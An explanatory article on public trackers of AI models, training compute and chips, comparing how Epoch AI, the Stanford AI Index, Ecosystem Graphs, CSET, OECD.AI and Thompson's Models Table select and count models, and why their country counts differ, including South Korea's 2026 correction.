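# Public trackers of AI models, compute and hardware, and why their figures differ

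## What do these trackers record, and which of them collect their own data?

An artificial intelligence (AI) tracker is a public dataset or table, updated over time, that records AI models, the computation used to train them, or the hardware they run on. Research institutes and international organisations run most of the well-known trackers, though one person maintains a widely used table. Governments, journalists and researchers use trackers to find out, for example, how many leading models came from China in a given year, or how fast the world's stock of AI chips is growing. In 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, proposed building its own database of large AI models but then used an existing Stanford tracker instead, according to *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2024).

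Many developers no longer publish the facts about their models that trackers record. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size, training data and training time of several of their most resource-intensive models. The people who maintain trackers therefore have to estimate much of what they record, and they can reach different figures for the same model. They also count different things under similar names, and some copy data from other trackers.

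### The quantities

Most trackers count models, not products. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* gives ChatGPT as an example of a system (a program that people use) and GPT-4 as an example of a model (a collection of numbers that a computer learned during training).

Those numbers are the **parameters**, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion. Many newer models have two counts, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on any one piece of text. The Chinese company Alibaba puts both counts in the name of Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active ones. If one tracker recorded the total and another recorded the active count, their figures for this model would differ by a factor of more than ten, though both would be correct.

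Developers measure training text in **tokens**, units roughly the length of a short word or part of a word. Stanford HAI reports that leading models train on tens of trillions of them. It charts the size of the training dataset, while the *Models Table*, a list of language models kept by Alan D. Thompson, gives all the tokens a model processed, including repeat passes over the same text and later fine-tuning. If a developer trained a model on a dataset of 10 trillion tokens twice, Stanford HAI's method would give 10 trillion and the *Models Table*'s at least 20 trillion.

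**Training compute** is the total amount of arithmetic done in training. It is measured in **FLOP**, or floating-point operations, which are single steps such as an addition or multiplication. Because the totals are so large, reports often use the petaFLOP, which is 10^15 FLOP. In its 2024 report, Stanford HAI put AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, at 470 petaFLOP (4.7 × 10^17 FLOP) and Google's Gemini Ultra, from 2023, at 50 billion petaFLOP (5 × 10^25 FLOP), about a hundred million times as much. Chip makers also use FLOP per second, which measures speed rather than total compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, calls a model "large-scale" if its training compute is above 10^23 FLOP, a threshold also used in some AI regulation. Gemini Ultra used 500 times that amount.

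The common unit for hardware is the **H100-equivalent**. The H100 is an AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Chips differ greatly in speed, so a plain count is a poor measure of their total computing power. Analysts instead count a chip with twice the computing performance of an H100 as two H100-equivalents. According to the 2026 AI Index, the world's AI chips from the major designers totaled about 17.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

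### The trackers

Epoch AI keeps the largest public database of AI models, with more than 3,500 models dating back to 1950. It grew out of the data for a 2022 report, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. An automated search looks for new models every week and staff add others by hand. Epoch AI expects major models to be in the database within two weeks of release. Many entries include notes on how staff arrived at an estimate and a label for how uncertain it is. The database grows so quickly that its documentation, *Data on AI Models* (2025), still gives the count as "over two thousand". Much of what other publications report about "notable" models, meaning those that meet at least one of Epoch AI's tests of importance, comes from this database. Epoch AI also compiles data on AI chips.

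The AI Index is a report on AI research, investment, education, policy and other topics, published annually since 2017. Its charts use snapshots of other people's datasets. For example, the 2026 edition used Epoch AI's list of models as of 12 February 2026.

Ecosystem Graphs, a separate Stanford project, began in March 2023. It covers foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks, and records the datasets used to build each one and the applications built on it. One entry usually covers a whole model family. For example, Llama 3, which Meta published in several sizes, has a single entry, whereas a tracker with one row per model could list each size separately.

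Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies technology and security policy, launched the *Emerging Technology Observatory* in 2022. This free data platform offers tools on research, chips, AI laws and the workforce. The Country Activity Tracker, the tool most relevant to this subject, compares countries by AI research papers, patents and private investment. It has no figures on the size of models or the compute used to train them. Its research figures come from the Merged Academic Corpus, a collection of over 280 million scholarly articles that CSET cannot publish in raw form because some of the data is under commercial licence.

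Papers with Code was a free website that linked machine-learning papers to their code, datasets and benchmark results (scores on standard tests). Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor started it in 2018, and Facebook bought it in December 2019 and closed it in July 2025, according to Coursera, an online course provider. Other trackers used it as a source, so it still matters for interpreting their figures.

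OECD.AI, which dates from 2020, is the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. Its compute data, described on the OECD's *AI Compute* page, shows where the major cloud companies rent out computers suited to AI.

Thompson's Models Table covers more than 800 language models, and the older charts on its page go back to April 2022. It gives parameter counts even for models whose developers haven't published them, such as Thompson's estimate of 5 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The page lists papers by researchers at MIT, Harvard, Apple and Microsoft among the work that relies on the table. A paid version has more content.

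The trackers differ most in what each row represents and in how old a figure may be when someone reads it.

| Tracker | One row stands for | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's model database | One model | Data file daily |
| AI Index | No rows of its own for models; charts show yearly counts by country, sector or company | Yearly |
| Ecosystem Graphs | One dataset, model family or application (568 in 2024, of which 359 were models) | Weekly, as of 2024 |
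| CSET's Country Activity Tracker | One country, field and year, such as France, robotics, 2022 | At least quarterly |
| CSET's Merged Academic Corpus | One article | Weekly |
| Papers with Code | One paper, with links to its code and results | None since July 2025 |
| OECD.AI compute data | One economy, with the cloud regions that major providers run there | No interval given |
| Models Table | One language model | Ongoing, with rows for 2026 |

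### Who takes data from whom

The AI Index depends on Epoch AI more than on any other tracker. The 2026 edition uses Epoch AI's data for the number of notable models per country and company, their parameters and training compute, the speed of AI chips, the world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents and the power capacity of AI data centres. A newspaper that cites "Stanford" for one of these figures and a think tank that cites Epoch AI are citing the same work. Their figures can still differ slightly, because Epoch AI keeps adding old models as well as new ones, which moves its live count for 2025 away from the one Stanford HAI printed.

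A figure's label doesn't always show its source. The 2024 AI Index presented the training costs of leading models as "AI Index estimates", but Epoch AI's team did the underlying work, using the type, number and running time of the chips. Other parts of the Index don't rely on Epoch AI. The count of data centres comes from Cloudscene, a data-centre directory, and Stanford HAI publishes its estimates of carbon emissions from training under its own name.

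The AI Index also changes its sources between editions. In 2024 it took its figures on foundation models solely from Ecosystem Graphs, and its figures on publications and patents from CSET. Since 2025 it has used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for publications. A difference in publication counts between editions may therefore reflect a change of source rather than a change in how much was published. Counts from the same source may not be comparable either. Stanford HAI warned in 2024 that CSET had changed its methods and data sources since the previous year.

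Epoch AI collects its own data, but it found some of the models through other sources. The *Acknowledgements* by Owen and Rahman, who wrote the database's documentation, list places where Epoch AI's staff found one or more models to include, including Papers with Code, Ecosystem Graphs, Thompson's table, a leaderboard of Chinese language models, and Hugging Face, the website where many developers publish their models. Epoch AI takes the facts about a model from the developer's own publication where it can, and otherwise makes an estimate. If Epoch AI and Thompson both list an obscure model, one may have learned of it from the other, so the overlap is poor evidence that their coverage is complete. But if they give similar training compute or size for it, the acknowledgement alone is no reason to think that one copied the number.

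CSET mostly processes data that others have collected. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the Merged Academic Corpus lists five outside sources: The Lens, a commercial database of papers and patents; the preprint server arXiv; Semantic Scholar; OpenAlex; and Papers with Code. CSET may no longer use Papers with Code, since the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for a related dataset lists only the other four. CSET removes duplicates and uses automated classifiers to decide which articles are about AI. It handles patents and investment in much the same way. For the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Country AI Activity Metrics*, the dataset that feeds the Country Activity Tracker, CSET buys or downloads patent records from three suppliers and investment records from Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies, and then applies its own definition of an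 AI patent or an AI company. CSET compiled at least one dataset by hand, on the supply chain for advanced chips, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Direct access to our data*.

When the AI Index moved from CSET to OpenAlex, its publication counts did not become fully independent of CSET's, because OpenAlex is also one of CSET's suppliers. An article missing from OpenAlex is missing from the Index and may be missing from CSET's corpus too, unless another supplier has it. The Index and CSET each use their own software to decide what counts as AI. A gap between their totals could come from differences in classification or from CSET's extra sources, while a close match would be weak evidence that either has found all the papers.

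The remaining trackers gather most of their material directly. The maintainers of Ecosystem Graphs read new arXiv papers every day and follow developers' blogs, social media accounts and press coverage. They also check what outside contributors send in. The OECD uses cloud companies' public information about where their computers are. Thompson assembles his table himself. Interconnects, a publication about open models, describes a newer list in *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*. Its staff picked the list's 792 models by hand after following the data on Hugging Face.

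Even trackers that collect their own data often read the same document. When a developer publishes a parameter count, every tracker can copy it, and their agreement shows only that they copied correctly. Agreement on an undisclosed figure could mean more, but only if the trackers gathered it separately. For example, Stanford HAI and Thompson's Models Table both give 3 trillion parameters for Grok 4, which the American company xAI introduced in 2025. But Stanford HAI links to Epoch AI's table for its comparison, so a reader who finds the number at Stanford HAI, at Epoch AI and in the Models Table has at most two separate findings, and only one if Epoch AI and Thompson both started from the same public remark.

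## Which models does each tracker count?

Developers had published more than 2 million models on Hugging Face by late 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Epoch AI's whole database had 3,731 in November 2026. Most of that gap is deliberate. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, and many uploads are slightly altered copies of someone else's model, so most people who run trackers pick out the models they think matter, and they use different criteria to do so.

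| List | What gets a model in | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, whole database | Someone documented it and actually trained it | 3,731 (November 2026) |
| Epoch AI, notable models | At least one of six tests of importance | 1,128 |
| Epoch AI, large-scale models | Training compute of at least 10^23 FLOP, or possibly that much | 521 |
| Epoch AI, frontier models | A place in the top 5 or top 10 by training compute on release | 138 |
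| Ecosystem Graphs | A foundation model that is prominent, influential or typical of its kind | 359 entries (2024) |
| Models Table | A language model that Thompson chooses to add | More than 800 (June 2026) |
| OECD.AI, Hugging Face data | Presence on Hugging Face | More than 2 million on the site (late 2025) |
| OECD.AI, cloud data | A cloud company sells access to it | No total given |

Epoch AI offers its whole database and its three subsets as separate data files, so when two people cite "Epoch AI's database", one may be using a list 27 times as long as the other's.

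### Epoch AI's subsets

To enter Epoch AI's full database, a model needs only reliable documentation that it exists and is relevant to machine learning, a component that learns, and evidence that someone trained it. The database includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, a learning machine from the early 1950s, although no paper is devoted to it. Epoch AI leaves out a theoretical work on similar systems because it involved no trained model.

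To count as notable, a model must also pass at least one of these tests, as the documentation gave them in June 2026:

- over 5,000 citations;
- training compute that cost over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater;
- over a million monthly active users;
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark;
- comparable historical significance;
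- equal importance of some other kind, in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

Once the most expensive model costs more than $100 million, the 1% rule sets a higher cost threshold than the $1 million minimum. In September 2025, Epoch AI put the cost of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars, so the threshold is at least $2 million, and it rises whenever a more expensive model sets a new record.

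For the performance test, a benchmark counts as recognised if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Staff can also accept other evidence. For example, they counted GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model, as state of the art because its developers had compared it with other models on a weather database, although the database is not itself a benchmark.

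The last test requires the most discretion. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that sets no record but does an important task unusually cheaply for its quality. Staff must also judge whether a task is "of genuine interest" and whether an old model was influential enough. Two careful people applying these rules to the same 3,731 models would probably produce somewhat different lists.

The tests also affect which kinds of developer appear on the list. A company's model can pass the cost test on the day it is released, while citations take years to build up, so a recent university model has fewer ways to qualify. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) found that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023. These percentages are industry's share of expensive, popular or record-setting models, not of all models.

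The large-scale and frontier subsets depend on compute alone. The large-scale threshold is fixed, so more models cross it as computing gets cheaper. The frontier threshold moves, because a model has to rank near the top in compute when it is released. Models keep the frontier label after others overtake them, so the subset has accumulated 138 models.

About 70% of the models in Epoch AI's database are not notable. Epoch AI's staff came across some of these while researching other subjects, such as progress in algorithms or AI for biology. A rise in the number of biology models in the full database could therefore mean that biologists were building more of them, or only that Epoch AI had started a project on biology.

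### Conflicting versions of the rules

Epoch AI's pages give conflicting versions of two of its rules. One is the citation threshold, which was 5,000 in the documentation in June 2026 but still 1,000 on the main database page in July. A later version of that page, from when the database had grown to over 3,700 models, also gave the lower figure. A model with 2,000 citations that met no other criterion would be notable according to the database page but not the documentation.

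The higher citation threshold is probably the one in use. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, from early 2024, gave the threshold as 1,000 in a sentence that listed four criteria and did not mention cost. The main page has nearly the same sentence, although another answer on that page includes cost. The sentence on the main page looks like old text that nobody updated. Epoch AI's changelog has no entry for the citation threshold, so the change could have happened at any time between early 2024 and June 2026.

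Epoch AI's pages give different definitions of a frontier model. The main page defined it as a model in the top 10 by training compute in both September 2025 and July 2026, as did the documentation overview in June 2026. But the guide to the database's fields used the top 5 as of November 2026. The changelog records that staff "clarified" the criterion on 2 May 2025, but doesn't give the old or new wording. They may have switched to the top 5 then without updating the other pages, or they may have switched in the second half of 2026. Someone who needs to know could download the data and check whether any model labelled as frontier ranked between sixth and tenth when it was released.

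An older article that cites Epoch AI's database may well be using only the notable models, a smaller set than the full database. In early 2024 Epoch AI recommended the file of notable models over the full one, and until 22 July 2025 its documentation covered only notable models.

### Missing values and late entries

Being on the list doesn't mean that a model has useful data attached. Epoch AI's field guide gives the share of the 3,731 models for which each field is filled in:

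| Field | Models with a value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's country | 3,640 | 98% |
| Parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Citations | 1,484 | 40% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
| Training cost | 225 | 6% |

A chart of training compute can include at most 1,429 models, and Epoch AI's online chart leaves out any model that lacks the figures it plots. The 521 models labeled large-scale include some that may have reached 10^23 FLOP but are not confirmed to have done so.

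An empty cell can mean that the developer kept the number secret, or that nobody has looked for it yet. In early 2024, Epoch AI's reviewers could leave optional fields blank on purpose. Bommasani and colleagues explain that the maintainers of Ecosystem Graphs write "Unknown" for something that must exist but that they can't find, such as a model's training emissions, and "None" for something that may not exist at all, such as a model card (a developer's summary of a model's uses and limits). A researcher can count the "Unknown" entries to measure how secretive developers are, but can't do this with the blanks in Epoch AI's file.

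Trackers also add new models late. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. The most recent part of any count is therefore too low, and a chart that runs up to the present can show a slowdown that isn't real. The 2026 edition of the AI Index also probably missed some of the lesser-known models of 2025, because it uses a snapshot from only six weeks after the year ended.

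The database covers some fields and periods better than others. In June 2026 it had 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from 2018 onwards, which Epoch AI considers its most thorough coverage. Epoch AI warns that more specialised fields, such as audio generation, are probably less well covered. For 2010 to 2018 the database had only 131 language models and 152 vision models. It had 215 models in total from before 2010, and most of these came from textbooks and reviews rather than a systematic search. The database is therefore a poor guide to how many early models existed, though it can show which ones people remember.

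Epoch AI searches most thoroughly for models trained with the most compute. To find those above 10^25 FLOP, it went through recent releases from leading developers, models with high benchmark scores and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. In its forecasts of model numbers, Epoch AI notes that models well below the largest of their day are less likely to be notable or publicly documented. As 10^25 FLOP becomes an ordinary amount of compute, its count may therefore miss more of the models above that level.

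### Ecosystem Graphs, the Models Table and OECD.AI

Ecosystem Graphs includes a foundation model if its maintainers consider it socially salient, think it has outsized impact or see it as representing a broader class, with no numerical tests. The last criterion admits models that would not qualify on fame alone. For example, the maintainers wanted at least one music model. They accept that salience is subjective, so they are open to requests. Representatives of the South Korean government contacted them about Korean models that English-language media had missed, so a country's total can depend partly on who makes requests.

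Bommasani and colleagues reported that the list had 128 models at its launch in March 2023. By 2024 it had 359. Developers released many models in that period, but the maintainers were also still adding older ones, so the increase overstates the growth of the field. The maintainers warned that their work would fall increasingly short: in one week of May 2024, developers released more than 50 datasets, models and applications.

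Thompson defines every column of the *Models Table* but sets no minimum requirements for inclusion. The table lists both Samsung's TRM, which has 7 million parameters, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Thompson estimates has 10 trillion. One column shows whether a model is available to the public, has only been demonstrated, or was never released. Thompson uses "language model" loosely and includes models for proteins, robots and time-series forecasting. Even so, Epoch AI lists more than twice as many language models.

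OECD.AI shows data from other collections rather than choosing models one by one. In December 2025, its source list, *OECD.AI live data*, named two sources for models, Hugging Face and the OECD's own AIKoD database. The current list adds Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models.

OECD.AI's software retrieves whatever models are on Hugging Face, and its charts change every quarter. According to its method note, *Hugging Face*, a model counts as a language model if its task label contains a keyword such as "text-generation" or "token-classification". A small model that only picks out names in a sentence would therefore qualify, though few people would group it with GPT-4. Parameter counts were available for only about 13% of the Hugging Face models that had an upload date, compared with 64% of the models on Epoch AI's much shorter list.

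AIKoD ("AI knowledge on demand") covers models that people can rent. OECD researchers collect prices from the public websites of 51 cloud companies that sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software use a model running on the company's computers. According to the method note, *AIKoD data*, this leaves out undisclosed models and those that run only on a customer's own machines, and access restrictions in some countries, such as China, may leave newer providers underrepresented. AIKoD is much better suited to studying which models are on sale and at what price than to studying which models have been built.

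### Families and fine-tuned models

Much of the difference between trackers' totals comes from whether they count versions of a model separately. Developers often release a model in several sizes, update it every few months, or let others fine-tune it (train it further for a new purpose).

When a family has several sizes or versions, Epoch AI prefers the one that used the most compute and adds others if they are notable in their own right. In early 2024 it also had an "Exclude" mark that kept smaller members of a family out of the notable list, so that one design would not be overrepresented in statistics. Ecosystem Graphs goes further and gives each family a single entry. Its maintainers acknowledge that this hides differences in release dates, such as the largest Llama 3 model coming out after the smallest.

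Thompson tends to add a row for each release. In June 2026 the Models Table had eleven rows for models with 685 billion parameters. Eight were successive models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, beginning with DeepSeek-V3, and the other three were adaptations of DeepSeek's models by Perplexity, Microsoft and TNG. A reader could fairly count these as eleven models or as one model with ten revisions.

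AIKoD splits models most finely, treating every distinct combination of six traits as a separate model: base model name, variant, version, last update date, number of parameters and context window (how much text the model can handle at once). The same model with two context windows counts twice. Researchers enter "unknown" where a trait is missing, so a single model could also appear twice if one cloud company published the update date and another didn't.

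On Hugging Face, anyone can download a model, fine-tune it and upload the result, which gets its own identification number. The OECD says in its method note that it can't tell which models derive from others and that it may count some models twice. Epoch AI has had a field for the base model since November 2023, and the field is filled in for 709 entries, or 19%.

### Three models compared

Three models from Thompson's table show how the rules work in practice. KeyLM-75M-Instruct, an independent project, is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, and has only 75 million of them. Claude Opus 4.8 is a closed flagship model from Anthropic. R1 1776 is a version of DeepSeek-R1 that Perplexity, an American search company, fine-tuned and released in 2025. The Models Table row below shows actual listings, and the other rows follow from each tracker's rules.

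| List | KeyLM-75M-Instruct | Claude Opus 4.8 | R1 1776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, whole database | Eligible, but easily missed | Yes | Eligible |
| Epoch AI, notable | No | Yes | Only if it passes a test itself |
| Epoch AI, large-scale | No | Yes | Yes, if Epoch AI lists it |
| Ecosystem Graphs | Unlikely | Yes, perhaps within a family entry | Possible |
| Models Table | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OECD.AI, Hugging Face data | Yes | No | Yes |
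| OECD.AI, cloud data | Only if a cloud company sells it | Yes | Only if a cloud company sells it |

The small model appears in the trackers that include models regardless of importance. Claude Opus 4.8 is missing only from the Hugging Face data, because Anthropic does not publish its parameters. Anthropic does not disclose the model's compute either, so whether it also counts as a frontier model depends on an estimate of that compute and on whether the cut-off is the top 5 or the top 10.

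R1 1776, which Perplexity fine-tuned from a DeepSeek model, would count as large-scale because Epoch AI's compute figure for a fine-tuned model includes the training of the base model. DeepSeek did nearly all of the training counted in that figure, but the model would be listed under Perplexity in a tally by developer and under the United States in a tally by country.

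## Why do counts of models by country disagree?

Stanford HAI's 2024 report gives two counts of the AI models each country produced in 2023, one based on Epoch AI's list of notable models and the other on the foundation models in Ecosystem Graphs. France ranks third for notable models, with twice as many as the United Kingdom, but the United Kingdom ranks third for foundation models, with eight times as many as France.

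| Country | Notable models, 2023 | Foundation models, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61 | 109 |
| China | 15 | 20 |
| France | 8 | 1 |
| Germany | 5 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 8 |
| Canada | 4 | 3 |
| Israel | 4 | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3 | 4 |
| Singapore | 3 | 2 |
| Egypt | 2 | Not in the chart |
| Whole list, counting each model once | 89 | 149 |

The list of foundation models is about two-thirds longer than the list of notable models, so shares are a fairer comparison than raw counts. The United Kingdom contributed to about 4% of the notable models and 5% of the foundation models. France contributed to 9% of the notable models and less than 1% of the foundation models. Most of the reversal therefore comes from France's much smaller share of the foundation models.

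The counts differ partly because the lists cover different kinds of model. A notable model may do only one narrow task, whereas a foundation model has to be usable for many. Universities, alone or with companies, produced 40% of the notable models but only 25% of the foundation models, so a country that does a lot of specialised or academic work will tend to do better on Epoch AI's list. Neither chart names the models behind a country's total, so it isn't clear how many of France's eight are specialised or academic.

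### Which country a model belongs to

The rules for assigning models to countries may also have lowered France's count. Stanford HAI credits a country with a notable model if at least one author of the paper works at an institution "based in" that country. For foundation models, the institution has to be "headquartered in" the country. But when Stanford HAI introduced the headquarters rule, it said this was the same rule it had used for notable models, so the difference may only be loose wording.

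Taken literally, though, the two rules treat foreign companies' laboratories differently. A paper from the Paris laboratory of Meta, an American company, would count for France under a location rule, but only for the United States under a headquarters rule. Hugging Face is a similar case, with its headquarters in New York and a large office in Paris. Ecosystem Graphs had four Hugging Face models for 2023, but France's total was one, so at least three of the four did not count as French. A headquarters rule was less likely to lower the United Kingdom's count, because DeepMind and Stability AI, which had five foundation models between them that year, both have their headquarters in London.

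In *글로벌 초거대 AI 모델 현황 분석(2024년 조사)*, Bong (봉), an analyst at South Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute, used a third rule to count the large-scale models in Epoch AI's database. Bong assigned the models of any organisation with more than one nationality to the home country of its parent company. For example, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as both American and British, but Bong counted it as American only.

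| Count | Rule | DeepMind model, all authors in London | Meta model, all authors in Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index, notable models | Where an author's institution is based | United Kingdom | France |
| AI Index 2024, foundation models | Where an author's institution has its headquarters | United Kingdom | United States |
| Bong, large-scale models | Where the parent company comes from | United States | United States |

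Stanford HAI's counts don't always seem to follow its stated rule. The first version of its 2026 report credited Google, including DeepMind, with 12 notable models in 2025, but the United Kingdom with only one. Very likely, more than one of those 12 had an author in London. Stanford HAI probably uses the country that Epoch AI records for each developer instead of checking where every author works.

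All three counts include a joint model once for each country involved. If researchers in Toronto, Paris and Beijing write a paper together, Canada, France and China each get one whole model. The countries' totals can therefore add up to more than the number of models. In the chart of notable models for 2023, the totals for the ten countries shown add up to 109, but the list has only 89 models. The difference was much smaller for foundation models, with a combined total of 157 for 149 models. It was smaller still in the 2025 edition's count of notable models for 2024, with a combined total of 62 for 61 models.

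American institutions contributed to 69% of the 89 notable models of 2023. Dividing the American count by the sum of the ten countries' counts would give 56%, because that sum includes some models more than once.

### South Korea's missing models

According to press reports, the AI Index listed no South Korean models in its 2024 edition, one in 2025 and five in 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'... Regains Pride but Faces Investment Decline* (2025) described the one model as an increase from zero, although the two figures come from different datasets.

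The count of zero foundation models for South Korea came from Ecosystem Graphs. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford AI Index 2024 Report* (2024) compared South Korea's zero with 109 for the United States, 20 for China and 8 for the United Kingdom, which are the Ecosystem Graphs figures. Other commentators mixed the chart of foundation models with the chart of notable models. For example, Kim wrote in *Where is our AI command center?* that South Korea had no foundation model and was behind the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, but Egypt appears only in the chart of notable models.

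South Korea is also missing from that chart, but it could still have had one or two notable models, because the chart leaves out some countries that had them. Stanford HAI counted 21 notable models for the European Union, and France and Germany, the only EU members in the chart, account for 13 of these. The other eight came from EU countries that the chart omits.

Stanford HAI warned in a footnote that Ecosystem Graphs might "underreport models from certain nations like South Korea and China". The footnote is at the start of the part on foundation models, five pages before the chart of countries, and many readers would have missed it.

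Naver, the South Korean internet company that makes the HyperCLOVA models, objected to the data source. Lee (2024), in *Jungwoo Ha Naver Cloud AI Innovation Center Director*, reported a social media post by Ha, who ran AI research at Naver's cloud business. Ha wrote that the 2024 edition, unlike the previous one, relied on a paper by Stanford's own researchers that left out many major foundation models. HyperCLOVA was missing although it had nearly 100 citations, dozens of related papers and an API. Ha thought China's total of only 20 was enough to show something was wrong.

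The science ministry also protested, through the South Korean consulate in San Francisco. According to Jang (장, 2026), in the ZDNet Korea article *"韓 모델 또 누락"…'AI 3강' 노린 정부, 스탠포드 지표 정조준*, the ministry named five models or model families that already existed: Naver's HyperCLOVA X, LG's EXAONE, Samsung's Gauss, Konan Technology's Konan LLM and NCSoft's VARCO.

The objections were right about the main point. Using data that Epoch AI had published by February 2025, Bong found eight large-scale South Korean models from 2023, including all five that the ministry had named. Three of the eight were versions of Gauss, which Ecosystem Graphs would probably have treated as one family, leaving six entries. That would have been enough to put South Korea fourth, between the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates. Ha's example was weaker, because the original HyperCLOVA dates from 2021 and would not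 have counted towards 2023, although its successor, HyperCLOVA X, would have.

| Publication | Year of the models | Dataset | South Korean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index 2024 | 2023 | Ecosystem Graphs | 0 |
| Bong | 2023 | Epoch AI, large-scale | 8 |
| AI Index 2025 | 2024 | Epoch AI, notable | 1 |
| Bong | 2024 | Epoch AI, large-scale | 3 |
| AI Index 2026, first version | 2025 | Epoch AI, notable | 5 |
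| AI Index 2026, corrected | 2025 | Epoch AI, notable | 8 |

From 2023 to 2024, the AI Index count of South Korean models rises from zero to one, while Bong's falls from eight to three. Bong's figures are the better guide to the direction of change because they use the same list and rules for both years, but they still depend on how well Epoch AI searched for South Korean models in each year.

The choice between Epoch AI's lists affects the comparison of the United States and China even more. For 2024, Bong counted 63 American and 45 Chinese large-scale models, using data from 6 February 2025. Stanford HAI used data from less than six weeks later and counted 40 American and 15 Chinese notable models. China had 71% as many models as the United States in Bong's count and 38% as many in Stanford HAI's. Chinese companies released many models that used enough compute to be large-scale but did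 not yet qualify as notable. Alibaba alone had 15 large-scale models in 2024, the same as Stanford HAI's count of notable models for all of China.

### The correction of 2026

In its 2025 report, Stanford HAI acknowledged that Epoch AI might overlook models from countries that receive less coverage, and invited readers to report missing ones. The South Korean government did so in 2026. Its science ministry first announced, on 13 April, that South Korea ranked third in the world with five notable models (The Korea Times, *Korea ranks 3rd globally in key AI models*, 2026). Ten days later, the ministry said that the count had omitted some models and that Stanford HAI would correct it to eight (DigitalToday, 2026).

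Stanford HAI made the correction in the later version of its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), which gives South Korea eight models. It replaced its Epoch AI snapshot of 12 February with one of 22 April, which also changed other countries' totals.

| Notable models from 2025 | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 59 |
| China | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 |
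| Singapore | Not in the chart | 1 |
| Canada, France, Hong Kong, United Kingdom | 1 each | 1 each |
| Whole list | 95 | 102 |

The American count rose by nine although the whole list grew by only seven, so Epoch AI must have either removed some models while adding a larger number, or changed or filled in the country of some already listed. A country's total can therefore change between snapshots even if nobody has found a new model from that country.

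The three South Korean models added came from companies that the first version had missed. According to a ZDNet Korea headline linked from Jang's article, the original five models came only from LG and Naver. The eight also include Upstage's Solar Open 100B, SK Telecom's A.X K1 and a model from NC AI. All three companies were taking part in a government project to develop South Korean foundation models, which supplied five of the eight models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026). The government announced its first evaluation of the project's models in January 2026, so some of them were probably very new when Epoch AI's data for the first version was gathered.

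South Korea now plans to supply its data before a report comes out. Jang reports that an AI policy centre, which opened on 30 June 2026, will compile information on the country's models and send it to foreign organisations that publish AI rankings. A national list should help outsiders find all the models, which is hard because South Korean companies vary in how much they publish about them. It could also make South Korea's count more complete than those of countries that send nothing.

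One of the eight models, Naver's HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B, also raises the question of whether a model with foreign components counts as South Korean. Venture Square reported that its image-processing component, including the parameters, came from Alibaba's Qwen. In January 2026 the science ministry dropped Naver from the government project because the model did not meet the standard for originality, according to DigitalToday's *government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project*. Three months later, the ministry included the model among the eight that showed South Korea's progress.

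These decisions can be consistent, because the government project was meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology, while the AI Index rule is based only on where the authors' institutions are. But the Index's rule is of little use for judging how much of a model a country built itself. *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (Lee, 2026) reported that South Korean developers published 1,845 models on Hugging Face from January to August 2026. They had built 49.3% of these on Chinese models, 35.9% on American models and 14.9% on South Korean ones. A count by developer's country would list all 1,845 as South Korean.

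Both versions of the 2026 figures are still in circulation. By 8 June, a Taiwanese news report, *美中稱霸全球AI市場 韓國K-AI四大企業競逐核心模型* (Wu [吳], 2026), was using the corrected totals of 59, 35 and 8. In November, *South Korea Targets Top-Three AI Status as Model Output Trails Rivals* (EconoTimes, 2026) still gave South Korea five. Both versions have the same title and year, so the easiest way to tell them apart is by the snapshot date in a footnote.

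### Why China's count did not double

The 2025 edition of the AI Index gave China 15 notable models for 2024, and the first version of the 2026 edition gave it 30 for 2025. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) concluded that China's count had doubled, while the American count had grown from 40 to 50. But Stanford HAI wrote in the 2026 edition that the number of new models had declined in every major geographic area.

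The counts differ because Epoch AI, which keeps adding older models to its database, revised its count for 2024. The worldwide totals show how large such revisions can be.

| Year of the models | 2024 edition | 2025 edition (17 March 2025) | 2026 edition, first version (12 February 2026) | 2026 edition, corrected (22 April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 89 | 105 | 119 | 119 |
| 2024 | – | 61 | 98 | 98 |
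| 2025 | – | – | 95 | 102 |

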